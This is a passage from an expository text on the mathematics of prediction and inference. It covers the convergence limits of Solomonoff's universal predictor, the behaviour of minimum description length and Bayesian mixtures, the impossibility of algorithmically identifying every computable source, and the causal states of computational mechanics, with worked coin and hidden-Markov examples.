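The computability assumption matters more for sources designed to defeat M. For any given predictor, Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz constructed a stationary ergodic source on which its errors never stop. Their construction also works against M, but the resulting source is not computable, because the outputs of its hidden states depend on M's predictions, which no program can calculate. Sterkenburg argues that computability is still a restrictive assumption about the world. Calling M universal on this basis requires believing that nature produces only computable sources, and he finds that belief hard to evaluate.

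In practice, the size of K(μ) limits the guarantee more than the question of whether K(μ) exists. A source that endlessly repeats a random block of a billion bits is computable, but its shortest program has to contain the block, so K(μ) is about a billion bits. M could then do no better than guessing throughout the first block and still satisfy the bound. Nobody knows how long a program for the distribution of English text would have to be. If it took a gigabyte, the bound would allow errors of 0.1 or more at about 277 billion steps. M's expected errors therefore have a definite limit for each computable source, but no single limit holds for all of them, which is consistent with Shields's result.

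The data also have to be typical of the source. If a fair coin lands heads a million times in a row, M will give heads a probability close to one, although the true probability is still one half. The theorem still holds because such sequences are so improbable.

Finally, the theorem guarantees that M converges only along the sequence that actually occurs, so it doesn't cover M's predictions after a past that the source never produces. Even along the observed sequence, M can greatly overestimate the probability of a rare event. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³) and a 0 otherwise. With a probability of about 45%, it never produces a 1. If it has produced only 0s, M gives a 1 at step n a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), which is at least some constant divided by n². Both probabilities tend to zero, and so does the difference between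 them, but M's probability is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. For estimating how often a rare disaster happens, this factor matters more than the difference.

A source may also be computable only in part. Suppose that every second bit repeats the one before it, and that the other bits follow no computable rule. Leike reports a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that covers such cases. If we rescale M's probabilities at every step so that they add up to one, its probabilities for the bits that a computable rule can predict in this way converge to one. Without the rescaling, this can fail, because some of M's probability may remain on the sequence having ended.

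### Random sequences on which M fails

A result that holds with probability one can still have exceptions, and researchers wanted to know whether any of them look like normal output of the source. Martin-Löf randomness is the usual way to define "normal output" precisely. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if, at every length, the code based on M saves at most a fixed number of bits compared with the ideal code for μ. Such a sequence passes every computable test of randomness. For example, if a sequence is random for a fair coin, its share of heads approaches one half. The source produces such a sequence with probability one.

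Several researchers tried to prove that M's predictions converge on all these sequences, and two published proofs contained errors. Hutter and Muchnik then showed that the claim is false for some choices of M. Their counterexample is for a fair coin, where the true probability of each bit is always one half. They build a sequence α of 0s and 1s. At step n, they add a 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and otherwise a 1. The string from the previous step has a probability of at most 2 × 2^(−n), so its two possible extensions can't both have a probability above 2^(−n). M therefore never gives the first n bits of α a higher probability than a fair coin does. The code based on M saves no bits on α, so α is random.

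They then construct a semimeasure that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences that come before α in alphabetical order. Wherever the next bit of α is a 0, every continuation with a 1 comes after α, so this semimeasure gives the 0 a probability of one. Mixing it with M, with weights of 8/9 and 1/9, yields another universal prior, because the mixture dominates everything that M dominates. But at a fixed fraction of all steps, the mixture gives the next bit of α a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2, so its predictions along α never converge to 1/2.

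This left open whether a better choice of M could avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proved that no universal mixture can, because each one fails to converge on some random sequence. On these sequences, the sum of M's probabilities for 0 and 1 also keeps falling short of one by at least a fixed amount. It remained an open problem whether some universal semimeasure that is not a mixture does better. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's two, from the fair coin to other computable distributions that meet a boundedness condition. Saarinen regards this as a further reason to doubt that Solomonoff's predictor is a gold standard for learning.

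This counterexample matters little for predicting a computable source. A fair coin produces α with probability zero, and α was constructed using M's own values, which no program can compute. Lattimore and Hutter also report a result by Kenshi Miyabe that every choice of M converges on all sequences that meet a stricter definition of randomness, called 2-randomness. A fair coin also produces a 2-random sequence with probability one.

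Hutter and Muchnik found a predictor that converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable source. It is a mixture over a smaller class of candidates than M uses. Each candidate either is a proper measure or loses almost no probability up to some fixed length and then gives every longer string probability zero. But the predictor doesn't dominate all semicomputable semimeasures, and Lattimore and Hutter note that nobody knows how fast it converges. M can fail to converge on some random sequences, but these have total probability zero, and M's total expected error has a finite bound.

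## Does the shortest description identify the source?

Solomonoff's M predicts by averaging over every candidate on its list, without choosing one as the source. To reach the third rung of the ladder, a program for the distribution, we have to choose one, and the natural choice is the candidate that describes the data in the fewest bits. For independent data, this choice is eventually correct. Without independence, the choice may keep changing forever, and its predictions can take exponentially longer than M's to become accurate. For some simple classes of sources, including coins, no algorithm can settle on the right candidate every time.

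Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a coin to show the difference between choosing the best hypothesis and averaging over all of them. The coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence so far makes 1/3 twice as likely as 2/3. The best hypothesis is therefore 1/3, but the best probability to give heads on the next flip is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which matches neither hypothesis. Predicting with 1/3 instead wastes an average of about 0.04 bits on the next flip. This waste shrinks toward zero as further flips move the weight to one hypothesis.

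### Two-part codes

A two-part code first states a model and then encodes the data with that model. If it takes K(Q) bits to state the model Q, the total length for a string x is

K(Q) + log₂(1/Q(x))

The minimum description length (MDL) method selects the model with the smallest total number of bits for the model and the data. Suppose the list contains a fair coin, which takes 1 bit to state, and the 70% coin, which takes 8. For ten flips with seven heads, the totals are 11 bits for the fair coin and 16.8 for the 70% coin, so MDL selects the fair coin. For a thousand flips with 700 heads, the totals are 1,001 and about 889, so it selects the 70% coin. The 70% coin saves about 0.12 bits per flip on such data, which makes up for its longer description after about 60 flips. A model that listed all thousand flips would fit them perfectly, but it would take about a thousand bits to state.

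MDL can use the same list of models and the same weights as a Bayesian mixture. If each model Q has an initial weight of 2^(−K(Q)), the model with the shortest total description length is also the most probable given the data. The mixture adds the contributions of all the models, while MDL keeps only the largest contribution.

The choice still depends on how many bits we assign to each model. Vitányi and Li study an ideal version of MDL that selects the hypothesis H that minimizes K(H) + K(D | H). K(H) is the length of the shortest program that outputs H, and K(D | H) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D given H as input.

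Ideal MDL can go wrong when the data are too regular for a hypothesis. The code built for a fair coin needs a million bits to describe a million heads in a row, but a short program can print them whatever hypothesis it is given. Ideal MDL therefore gives "fair coin" and "always heads" nearly the same total description length, although by Bayes's rule the data all but exclude the fair coin.

Vitányi and Li prove that ideal MDL and Bayes's rule select much the same hypothesis under a condition that excludes such cases. Roughly, the data must be random relative to every hypothesis under consideration, and each hypothesis must be random relative to the prior. Data are random relative to a hypothesis if no program describes them in many fewer bits than the hypothesis's own code. This holds for typical output of the hypothesis but not for a million heads from a fair coin. A hypothesis is random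 relative to the prior if its shortest description is about as long as its prior probability implies, which is always true for Solomonoff's kind of prior.

### Separating pattern from noise

A two-part code also divides the information in the data into a regular part and a random remainder. There are generally many ways to make this division. Vitányi and Li point out that the relevant information in a painting could be the image, the brush strokes or even finer detail, depending on our interests.

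In 1973, Kolmogorov proposed a rule for making the division when every model is a finite set of strings. We describe a string by first describing a set that contains it and then giving its position in the set. For a string of a thousand flips with 700 heads, one such set contains every string of that length with exactly 700 heads. Giving a position in this set takes about 876 bits, and describing the set takes little more than the numbers 1,000 and 700. The set of all strings of a thousand flips is simpler to describe, but giving a position in it takes 1,000 bits. If the set contains only the observed string, no position is needed, but describing the set takes as many bits as describing the string.

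Kolmogorov's minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest set for which the description of the set and the string's position in it are together as short as the shortest program for the string. If our thousand flips have no other pattern, the statistic will be close to the set of strings with 700 heads. The set's description then contains all the regularity in the data, leaving only noise in the position. The statistic recovers the fact that 70% of the flips in this string were heads, but it doesn't identify a coin as their source. No algorithm can find the statistic for every string.

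### Does the choice settle down?

If the flips are independent, MDL eventually settles on the true source. Suppose the true bias is 70% and a rival model has a bias of 71%. On average, the rival needs about 0.00035 more bits per flip. If its description is 10 bits shorter, its total will be shorter at first but longer after about 29,000 flips. By the law of large numbers, every wrong model's total eventually exceeds the true model's. With infinitely many models on the list, there could always be another wrong one whose total is still shorter. But Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover showed in 1991, as Hutter reports, that MDL still selects the true distribution from some point on. According to Hutter, the reasoning extends to stationary ergodic sources but essentially no further.

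MDL fails to identify the source when a wrong model becomes so similar to the true one that coding the data with it takes only a finite number of extra bits in total. In Hutter's example, the true source is a coin with a fixed bias. The wrong model is a coin whose bias changes from flip to flip, sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low, and approaches the true bias. With a suitable choice of biases, the difference between the two code lengths for the data converges to the difference between the lengths of the two models' descriptions, but keeps crossing it. Each model then has the shorter total length infinitely often, so MDL switches between them for ever.

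Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, give a version that is easy to calculate. Two sources, A and B, produce heads more and more reliably:

| Flip | Probability of heads under A | Probability of heads under B | Probability of all heads so far, B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 15/16 | 7/8 | 0.726 |
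| 4 | 15/16 | 31/32 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 63/64 | 31/32 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 63/64 | 127/128 | 0.744 |

The ratio in the last column approaches about 0.742, falling below it after every odd number of heads and above it after every even number. Suppose the weights make A's description longer than B's by −log₂ 0.742, or about 0.43 bits. Then, as long as only heads appear, A has the shorter total after every odd number of flips and B after every even number. If A is the true source, the probability that every flip is heads is about 47%, and in that case MDL switches between A and B forever.

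This instability doesn't harm prediction, because both sources give heads a probability above 98% by the sixth flip. Hutter proved more generally in 2009 that, for any list of models that includes the true distribution, the predictions of the model MDL currently selects merge with the true ones with probability one. As with the mixture, the source doesn't have to be stationary and its symbols don't have to be independent. The data also don't have to be sufficient to identify the true model. MDL therefore reaches the second rung of the ladder whenever the true distribution is on the list, even if it never reaches the third.

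The theorem requires a list, so it doesn't apply directly to coins of every possible bias. Hutter considers this the theorem's most severe restriction, but notes that we can often replace a continuous class with a list, for example by allowing only computable parameters.

Hutter shows why, in general, we can't restore identification by grouping together the models we can't distinguish using the data, and then requiring MDL to find only the right group. Two models might agree on everything after the first symbol if that symbol is a 1, but behave like coins with different biases if it is a 0. Whether they belong in the same group then depends on the data.

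Poland and Hutter prove that the choice settles with probability one if the symbols are independent under every model and the true source always gives each symbol a probability of either zero or at least some fixed minimum. Source A violates the second condition because its probability of tails shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

### The price of choosing

The mixture also merges with the true distribution, but it can do so much faster. In the simplest case, each model on a list predicts one sequence with certainty. MDL uses the simplest model that fits the data so far and moves on to the next one when a prediction fails. If the true model is the millionth on the list, MDL may make 999,999 mistakes before reaching it. A mixture that predicts the most probable symbol makes, like M, at most one mistake per bit of the true model's description. If the model at position i takes 2 log₂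 i bits to describe, the limit for the millionth model is about 40 mistakes.

Poland and Hutter prove corresponding bounds for random sources. We add up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities over all symbols and all steps, and take the expected total. If the true distribution has an initial weight of 2^(−K), the bounds are

mixture: K ln 2

MDL: 2^K + K ln 2

For K = 20, the mixture's bound is about 14 and MDL's is about a million. For K = 1,000, the mixture's bound is 693 and MDL's has 302 digits. That bound still implies that the errors tend to zero, but it is too large to be useful for any amount of data we could collect.

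The MDL bound above is for a predictor that appends each possible next symbol to the data, finds the best two-part description of each result, and compares their lengths. A more common method selects one model from the data and uses that model's probabilities, and its bound is of the same order. Poland and Hutter liken this method to the usual practice in machine learning, where developers train a neural network with some penalty on complexity and then predict with that network alone.

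Another of their examples shows that the MDL bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. The list contains N models with equal weights. The true one produces heads forever, and the others produce 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 2 heads, followed by tails forever. After any number of heads up to N − 2, exactly one of the remaining models predicts that the next flip will be tails. The shortest description that continues with a tail is therefore as short as the shortest one that continues with a head, and the MDL predictor gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. If N is 2^20, it keeps doing so for about a million flips, and the squared errors add up to about 524,000.

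The mixture weights each prediction by the number of models that make it. Before the first flip, only one model in a million predicts a tail, so the mixture gives a tail a probability of one in a million. This probability becomes substantial only near the end, when few models are left. The mixture's squared errors add up to about 1.3.

This difference hardly shows in the code lengths. The shortest two-part description is never more than K bits longer than the ideal code for the true distribution, and the mixture has the same guarantee. In the example, both codes need at most 20 bits for any number of heads. A good compressor can therefore contain a model that predicts badly for a very long time.

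The gap is usually smaller than in this example, though *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) shows that it can be exponential even if every model on the list is a coin. Their earlier paper reports that MDL and the mixture behave similarly for smooth families of independent sources with a reasonable prior, with a total error that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

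### Predicting with the single shortest program

We can also skip the separate model and look for the shortest program that prints the data, as the ideal compressor in Sutskever's talk does. The monotone complexity of a string x, written Km(x), is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. M(x) is the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x, and its largest term is 2^(−Km(x)).

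The shortest program compresses about as well as M. For every computable distribution μ, Km(x) exceeds the ideal code length for x by at most K(μ) bits, up to a constant. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) asked whether the shortest program also predicts as well as M. The predictions come from the formula that turns any compressor into a predictor, in which the probability that symbol a follows x is 2^(Km(x) − Km(xa)).

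If the source always produces the same computable sequence, the formula gives the correct next symbol a probability of one at all but at most n steps, where n is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. But it can also give an incorrect symbol a probability of one at the same step. Hutter constructs a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros for ever, and nearly every other 64-bit program prints some number of zeros followed by a one. For about 2^64 steps, the shortest program that continues with a zero and the shortest that continues with a one are both 64 bits long, so the formula gives both symbols a probability of one. Over these steps, M's probabilities for a one add up to only about 44, because many more programs continue with a zero.

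The method fails for random sources. Since Km is a whole number of bits, the formula can only give probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its probability of heads for the 70% coin is therefore always wrong by at least 0.2. Rescaling the probabilities of heads and tails to add up to one gives values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. The closest of these to 0.7 is 2/3, so the error is still at least 0.03 at every step, however much data the predictor receives.

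Such errors can also lead to bad decisions. Hutter considers a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1, where wrongly predicting 0 gives a loss of 1 and wrongly predicting 1 gives a loss of 2/3. The best strategy is always to predict 1, which gives an average loss of 1/3 per flip. But on one universal machine, the shortest program for a random string is usually one bit shorter if the string continues with a 0. After rescaling, this gives 0 a probability of 2/3 and 1 a probability of 1/3. Predicting 0 then seems better, although its actual average loss is 1/2 per flip.

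Vitányi and Li concluded that, in the long run, the continuation with the shortest program is as good a prediction as the most probable one. They had shown that the two underlying quantities agree up to a constant factor. Hutter points out that this agreement isn't enough, because in the example above a factor of two is enough to reverse the choice. He does not suggest that the method would fail on sequences that occur in practice.

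Dominance doesn't show that the shortest program predicts well, although it was enough for M's predictions to merge with the true ones. Like M, 2^(−Km(x)) dominates every computable source, but Blackwell and Dubins's theorem compares probability distributions, and 2^(−Km(x)) isn't even a semimeasure. In a semimeasure, the values of x followed by a head and x followed by a tail add up to no more than the value of x. If the shortest program for x goes on to print a head, then x followed by a head has the same value as x. Since 2^(−Km) is positive for every string, adding the value of x followed by a tail makes the total too large.

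If we treat Km like gzip's code lengths, we can add up 2^(−Km) over all the long continuations that begin with each symbol, then rescale the totals to get a proper distribution. Dominance still limits this distribution's total expected error, just as it limits M's. The lengths of the shortest programs therefore contain enough information for good predictions, but to use it we again have to average over a great many programs.

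### When the truth is not on the list

These guarantees for MDL and mixtures assume that the true distribution is on the list. Poland and Hutter warn that both methods need this assumption in general, citing a 2004 paper by Grünwald and Langford.

When the true source is not on the list, the model that compresses best can be the worse guide for guessing outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and the list contains only a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The fair coin's code needs 1 bit per flip, while the other needs 1.34 on average because each tail takes 6.6 bits. MDL therefore settles on the fair coin, and the mixture moves nearly all its weight there too. But the fair coin gives no reason to guess heads rather than tails, so someone who relies on it may guess at random and be right half the time. Someone who relied on the 99% model would guess heads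 every time and be right on 80% of flips. The rankings differ because log loss penalizes the 99% model's overconfidence, whereas a count of wrong guesses does not.

Some statisticians say MDL has an advantage over Bayesian methods because it doesn't require the true distribution to be on the list of models. Hutter considers this exaggerated. Anyone can use MDL when the true distribution isn't on the list, but it works well only if that distribution is at least close to some model on the list. Similar results exist for Bayesian mixtures under the same condition.

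### Can an algorithm name the source?

The shortest description exists whether or not anyone can find it. E. M. Gold, a pioneer of formal learning theory, studied which sources an algorithm could identify from data. In Gold's framework, the algorithm reads the data one symbol at a time and guesses the source after each. It identifies the source in the limit if it changes its guess only finitely many times and its final guess is correct. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached its final guess. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to telling a driver to turn right at the last intersection when the driver doesn't know which intersection is the last.

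No finite amount of data can make the guess certain, even for a source without any randomness. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2014) mentions a string of about 30 bits that looks like the start of π in binary but is also the start of the fraction 47627751/15160384. More bits would eventually separate these two, but other candidates would always remain.

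Vitányi and Chater prove that identification in the limit is nevertheless possible for many random sources. If the data are independent draws from one of a set of candidate distributions, and an algorithm can list a working program for each candidate, then there is an algorithm that identifies the true distribution in the limit with probability one.

After n draws, their method takes the first n candidates on the list and keeps those whose probabilities all differ from the observed frequencies by less than √(ln n/n). It then picks the first of these, without using description lengths. With 99 candidate biases listed from 1% to 99% and a thousand flips that include 700 heads, the permitted difference is 0.083. Every bias from 62% to 78% passes, so the method picks 62%. After a million flips with 70% heads, the permitted difference is 0.0037, and only 70% passes. The permitted difference shrinks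 slowly enough that, with probability one, the true bias fails the test only finitely many times. Because the difference still shrinks to zero, each wrong bias fails every test from some point on.

The same approach works for suitable Markov sources, and for random grammars if the sentences are independent and the grammar's probabilities are fractions. Vitányi and Chater use this to answer an old question about how children learn exceptions. English speakers say "I like to sing" but not "I enjoy to sing", and children learn this mostly without correction. Gold had observed that a learner who guesses too large a language will never meet a sentence that proves the guess wrong. But if a grammar gives the incorrect sentence a probability of one in 10,000, the chance that it never occurs in a million sentences is less than one in 10^43, so its absence is strong evidence against the grammar.

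As Vitányi and Chater stress, the method finds only the distribution over sentences, which different grammars can share.

### Why no algorithm works for every coin

The theorem covers coins whose bias is a fraction, because an algorithm can list all the fractions. It doesn't cover all computable biases, because no algorithm can list them without including programs that fail to produce a number. If there were such a list, we could choose smaller and smaller intervals, each inside the one before, so that the i-th interval excludes the i-th bias on the list. The intervals would close in on a computable bias that is missing from the list.

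An early version of Vitányi and Chater's *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) claimed that an algorithm could still identify every computable bias. Bienvenu and colleagues proved that this is impossible, and Vitányi and Chater corrected the claim.

The core of the proof is easiest to see for an algorithm that supposedly identifies every computable bias with a probability of at least 90%. If a coin has a bias of 0.7, then after enough flips, say 10,000, the algorithm must output 0.7 with a probability of nearly 90%. If the bias is 0.7000001 instead, the probability of any event in the first 10,000 flips changes by at most about 0.00001, by Pinsker's inequality. The algorithm will therefore still output 0.7 almost as often, but that answer is now wrong. The same holds for every bias in a small interval around 0.7000001.

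We then repeat the argument inside this interval. We look for another bias that the algorithm names after some larger number of flips, and move to a smaller interval nearby that excludes it. A program can carry out this search, because each step only runs the algorithm on finitely many strings and computes its guesses precisely enough to see that they lie outside the new interval. The search always succeeds, because we assumed that the algorithm works for every computable bias. The intervals therefore close in on a computable bias. For this bias, the algorithm is wrong at infinitely many stages with nearly 90% probability, so it can't identify the bias with 90% probability.

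Bienvenu and colleagues' full proof is more involved and gives the stronger result that no algorithm can succeed on every computable bias with even a small fixed probability, such as 1%. The result also holds for other classes of sources, including Markov chains.

The impossibility proof is consistent with Barron and Cover's result that MDL eventually selects the true distribution. Their result concerns which model has the shortest total description, but no algorithm can make the comparison MDL requires if the list contains every computable bias. Vitányi and Chater criticize Barron and Cover for ignoring this when concluding that a large enough sample reveals any true distribution of finite complexity exactly.

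The result also doesn't prevent an algorithm from estimating a coin's bias, because the observed share of heads converges to the true bias for every coin, whether or not that bias is computable. The algorithm can get as close to the true bias as we like, but it can't always settle on a program that computes the bias exactly.

### Two distributions behind one sequence

Coins with different biases have different long-run shares of heads, so an infinite sequence of flips determines the bias. But for sources with memory, a single infinite sequence may not determine the distribution. Bienvenu and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that chooses between two behaviours.

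Suppose machine A imitates the 70% coin. Machine B first tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, either prints tails forever or imitates A. Once a head has appeared, B must be imitating A, so the two machines give the same probabilities to everything that follows. B gives any string containing a head half the probability that A does, so the code built for B is exactly one bit longer for that string. That difference never grows, so no further data from the same run can rule out B. Yet half of B's runs contain no heads, which would be practically impossible for A.

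MDL will favour A if A also has the shorter description, but this preference comes mainly from the descriptions, not the data. To gather strong evidence, we would have to restart the source. If 20 separate runs all contained heads, the probability of B producing that result would be less than one in a million.

A learner who sees only one sequence must therefore settle for naming some distribution for which the sequence is typical, in the sense of Martin-Löf randomness. Vitányi and Chater prove that an algorithm can do this in the limit if it can list the candidate distributions, even when the symbols depend on one another. The distribution it names may still differ from the true one in its prediction at some point. In their example, a sequence of nothing but a's is typical both for a source that always produces a's and for one that, after some fixed number of a's, has an even chance of switching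 to b's forever. At that point, the two sources assign different probabilities to the next symbol.

If the candidates are all the computable distributions, no algorithm can reach even this goal, but Bienvenu and colleagues show that a version of the shortest description does. For each candidate, they add the length of its description to the number of bits by which its code for the data exceeds the shortest program. Two-part MDL makes the same comparison, since the shortest program is the same for every candidate. But they use the largest excess at any point so far, rounded up to a whole number. A candidate's score can then never fall, so two candidates can't keep overtaking each other as they did in Poland and Hutter's example. The candidate with the lowest score eventually stays the same, and the sequence is typical for it.

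Finding the lowest score requires an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. Barmpalias and Stephan (2018) showed in *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* that the device is powerful enough exactly when it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function, which no ordinary computer can do.

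Without such a device, an algorithm can achieve less. Bienvenu and colleagues construct one that, from some point on, outputs only distributions for which the sequence is typical. But it may keep changing its answer forever, and there is no limit on how poorly the later answers fit. Barmpalias and Stephan construct another that outputs one correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often. Someone watching its answers could never be sure which program was the correct one, because any of the others might also appear many times before it stopped appearing.

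## If the predictions are right, has the mechanism been learned?

Different mechanisms can produce the same distribution, as the bent coin, the urn and the digit-picking computer showed. When a source has hidden states, its perfect predictor can also be far larger than the source itself. Some sources with only two hidden states produce data that no predictor with finitely many states can predict perfectly.

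### A source with two hidden states

A hidden Markov model describes a source that is always in one of several states. At each step, the source outputs a symbol and either moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. Unlike in an ordinary Markov source, symbols from the distant past can help predict the next one even when the recent symbols are known.

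*Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) analyses a source with two states, A and B. In state A, it always outputs a 0, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either outputs a 0 and stays in B or outputs a 1 and returns to A, with equal probability.

A 1 tells the observer that the source is now in A, but a 0 leaves some doubt. To calculate how much, we can follow two numbers, the probabilities that the source has output only zeros since the last 1 and is now in A or in B. They start at 1 and 0. With each further zero, the number for A halves, and the number for B becomes half the sum of the two old numbers. They therefore go from 1 and 0 to 1/2 and 1/2, then 1/4 and 2/4, then 1/8 and 3/8. After n zeros they are 1/2ⁿ and n/2ⁿ, so the probability that the source is in B is n/(n + 1). In B, it outputs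 a 1 half the time, which gives

probability of a 1 after n zeros = n/(2(n + 1))

| Zeros since the last 1 | Probability of being in B | Probability that the next symbol is 1 | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/64 |

The probability of a 1 keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it, so no two counts of zeros give the same prediction. A perfect predictor therefore has to count zeros without limit, even though the source has only two states. A short program can do the counting, so the rule for the distribution is still simple, but the memory the program needs has no upper limit.

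The hidden state also carries information that the symbols don't, so even a perfect predictor lacks it. Someone who could see the state would have no uncertainty about the next symbol in A and one bit in B. The source spends half its time in each state, so they would need 0.5 bits per symbol on average. Someone who sees only the symbols needs about 0.678 bits per symbol, which is the source's entropy rate. No amount of data closes this gap, and a compressor that reaches the entropy rate usually still can't determine which state the source is in.

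### The smallest memory for perfect prediction

Computational mechanics, a theory developed by the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues, describes what a perfect predictor has to remember. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two pasts in the same group, which they call a causal state, if each possible future has the same probability after one past as after the other. A coin has one causal state, because past flips don't affect future ones. The alternating source HTHTHT has two. The two-state source above has infinitely many, one for each count of zeros.

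The causal state is as useful for prediction as the entire past, since all the pasts in a group have the same future probabilities. No smaller memory is enough. Suppose a predictor for the two-state source treats one zero and two zeros as the same situation. It must use one probability for both, and the best choice is 2/7, the weighted average of 1/4 and 1/3. This is wrong in both situations, so by Gibbs' inequality it wastes bits in both. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in general that a grouping of pasts predicts perfectly only if no group mixes different causal states, apart from pasts with a total probability of zero. Any such grouping therefore has at least as many groups as there are causal states.

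A predictor can also keep its causal state up to date without storing the past. Two pasts in the same causal state give every future the same probability. This includes the futures that begin with a 0, so the two pasts still share a causal state after a 0 occurs. The same holds for any other symbol, so the current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. The causal states and these transitions form what Crutchfield calls the ε-machine.

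We can measure the size of this memory by the entropy of the causal states. For the two-state source, *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives about 2.71 bits. The entropy is finite even though there are infinitely many causal states, because long runs of zeros are rare. The source itself has 1 bit of memory, because it is in state A or B with equal probability.

*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls the ε-machine a process's "effective theory" and compares it to equations of motion. That is fair if the theory only has to summarise the process's behaviour. But the ε-machine depends only on the distribution, so it is the same for every mechanism with that distribution. Its states are called "causal states", but Shalizi and Crutchfield explain that they use causality only "in an extremely weak sense", in which one kind of event regularly follows another.

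### Generators that are smaller than any predictor

Löhr and Ay (2009), in *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*, stress that the ε-machine is generally not the smallest hidden Markov model that can generate a process, and complain that the literature often blurs the distinction. In their example, which is more extreme than the source above, a two-state model again generates the process, but there are uncountably many causal states, each containing at most two of the possible infinite pasts. Almost every difference between two pasts, however far back, changes the prediction slightly.

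Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) found in *Divergent Predictive States* that such sources are typical, since hidden Markov models with finitely many states generically need predictors with infinitely many. They also calculated how fast the required memory grows as the predictor becomes more precise. *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024) argues that many of those figures are wrong, and that their method of tracking the hidden state's probabilities is the well-known forward algorithm for hidden Markov models.

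Generators and predictors can differ even when both are tiny. Löhr and Ay consider a nearly fair coin that repeats its last result 55% of the time. A perfect predictor must store the last result, which takes a full bit because heads and tails are equally common. But a generator can produce sequences with the same statistics by copying the last result 10% of the time and tossing a fair coin otherwise. If it chooses in advance whether to copy, it needs to store the last result only when it is about to copy it. Its memory then has three states instead of the predictor's two, but an entropy of only about 0.57 bits.

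*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) showed that this generator isn't the smallest either. The paper gives the generator with the least memory for every source of 0s and 1s in which each symbol depends only on the one before. That generator never has more than two states, but it can have three different structures, depending on the source's probabilities. A single form of predictor covers all these sources. The gap between the predictor's memory and the generator's is largest when the source is almost a series of independent coin flips.

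Löhr and Ay also propose a weaker kind of prediction that the small generators can achieve. After n zeros from the two-state source, we pick state B with probability n/(n + 1) and state A otherwise, then run a copy of the source from that state. The copy's output has exactly the right distribution given the past, even though we need to store only one bit after the choice. This lets us imitate the source but not compress it, because arithmetic coding needs the probability of a 1, which we can't recover from the single state we picked.

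A predictor with finite memory can come very close to the performance of the perfect predictor. For the two-state source, suppose a predictor counts zeros up to four and treats "five or more" as a single case. This six-state predictor uses about 0.00005 more bits per symbol than the perfect one, or roughly 50 extra bits on a million symbols. A compressor could therefore be nearly optimal with a short counter, without needing anything that corresponds to A and B. With more data, a longer counter becomes worthwhile. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fits finite predictors to data from this source, and their estimated memory is expected to keep growing with the data instead of settling on the source's two states.

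*Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) calculates how much finite memory different tasks require. One example is an alarm that sounds 10% of the time in one hidden regime and 90% of the time in the other. The regime changes with probability 1/5 at each step. An observer with 29 states can give the probability of any future event to within about 10% of its true value, however far ahead the event lies. Generating the future one symbol at a time is harder if the machine's state depends only on the symbols it has output, because small errors add up. To keep the same accuracy for whole sequences, the paper's construction uses 257 states for 100 symbols and 3,139 for 10,000. If the machine can instead pick a hidden regime at random and then simulate the true mechanism, 31 states are enough for any length. Simulating the mechanism therefore saves memory in this example,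 but accurate prediction and generation don't require it.

### Which mechanism is it?

The infinite predictor for the two-state source can also serve as a mechanism. We can build a machine that reads its own output, counts the number n of zeros since the last 1, and prints a 1 with probability n/(2(n + 1)). Its output has the same distribution as the two-state machine's, so no compressor can distinguish the two machines from their output.

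The two machines respond differently to interference, however. Suppose one of them has printed four zeros since the last 1, and someone changes the fourth zero to a 1 before the machine continues. The counting machine reads the altered symbol and restarts its count, so it will certainly print a 0 next. The two-state machine doesn't read its output, so the change doesn't affect its hidden state, and it will print a 1 next with probability 2/5. After twenty repetitions of this test, we would almost certainly know which machine we have, since the two-state machine has less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of printing a 0 every time.

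In the undisturbed output of either machine, a 1 never directly follows another 1. So a predictor trained on that output would predict a 0 when given the altered sequence, which is right for the counting machine but wrong for the other.

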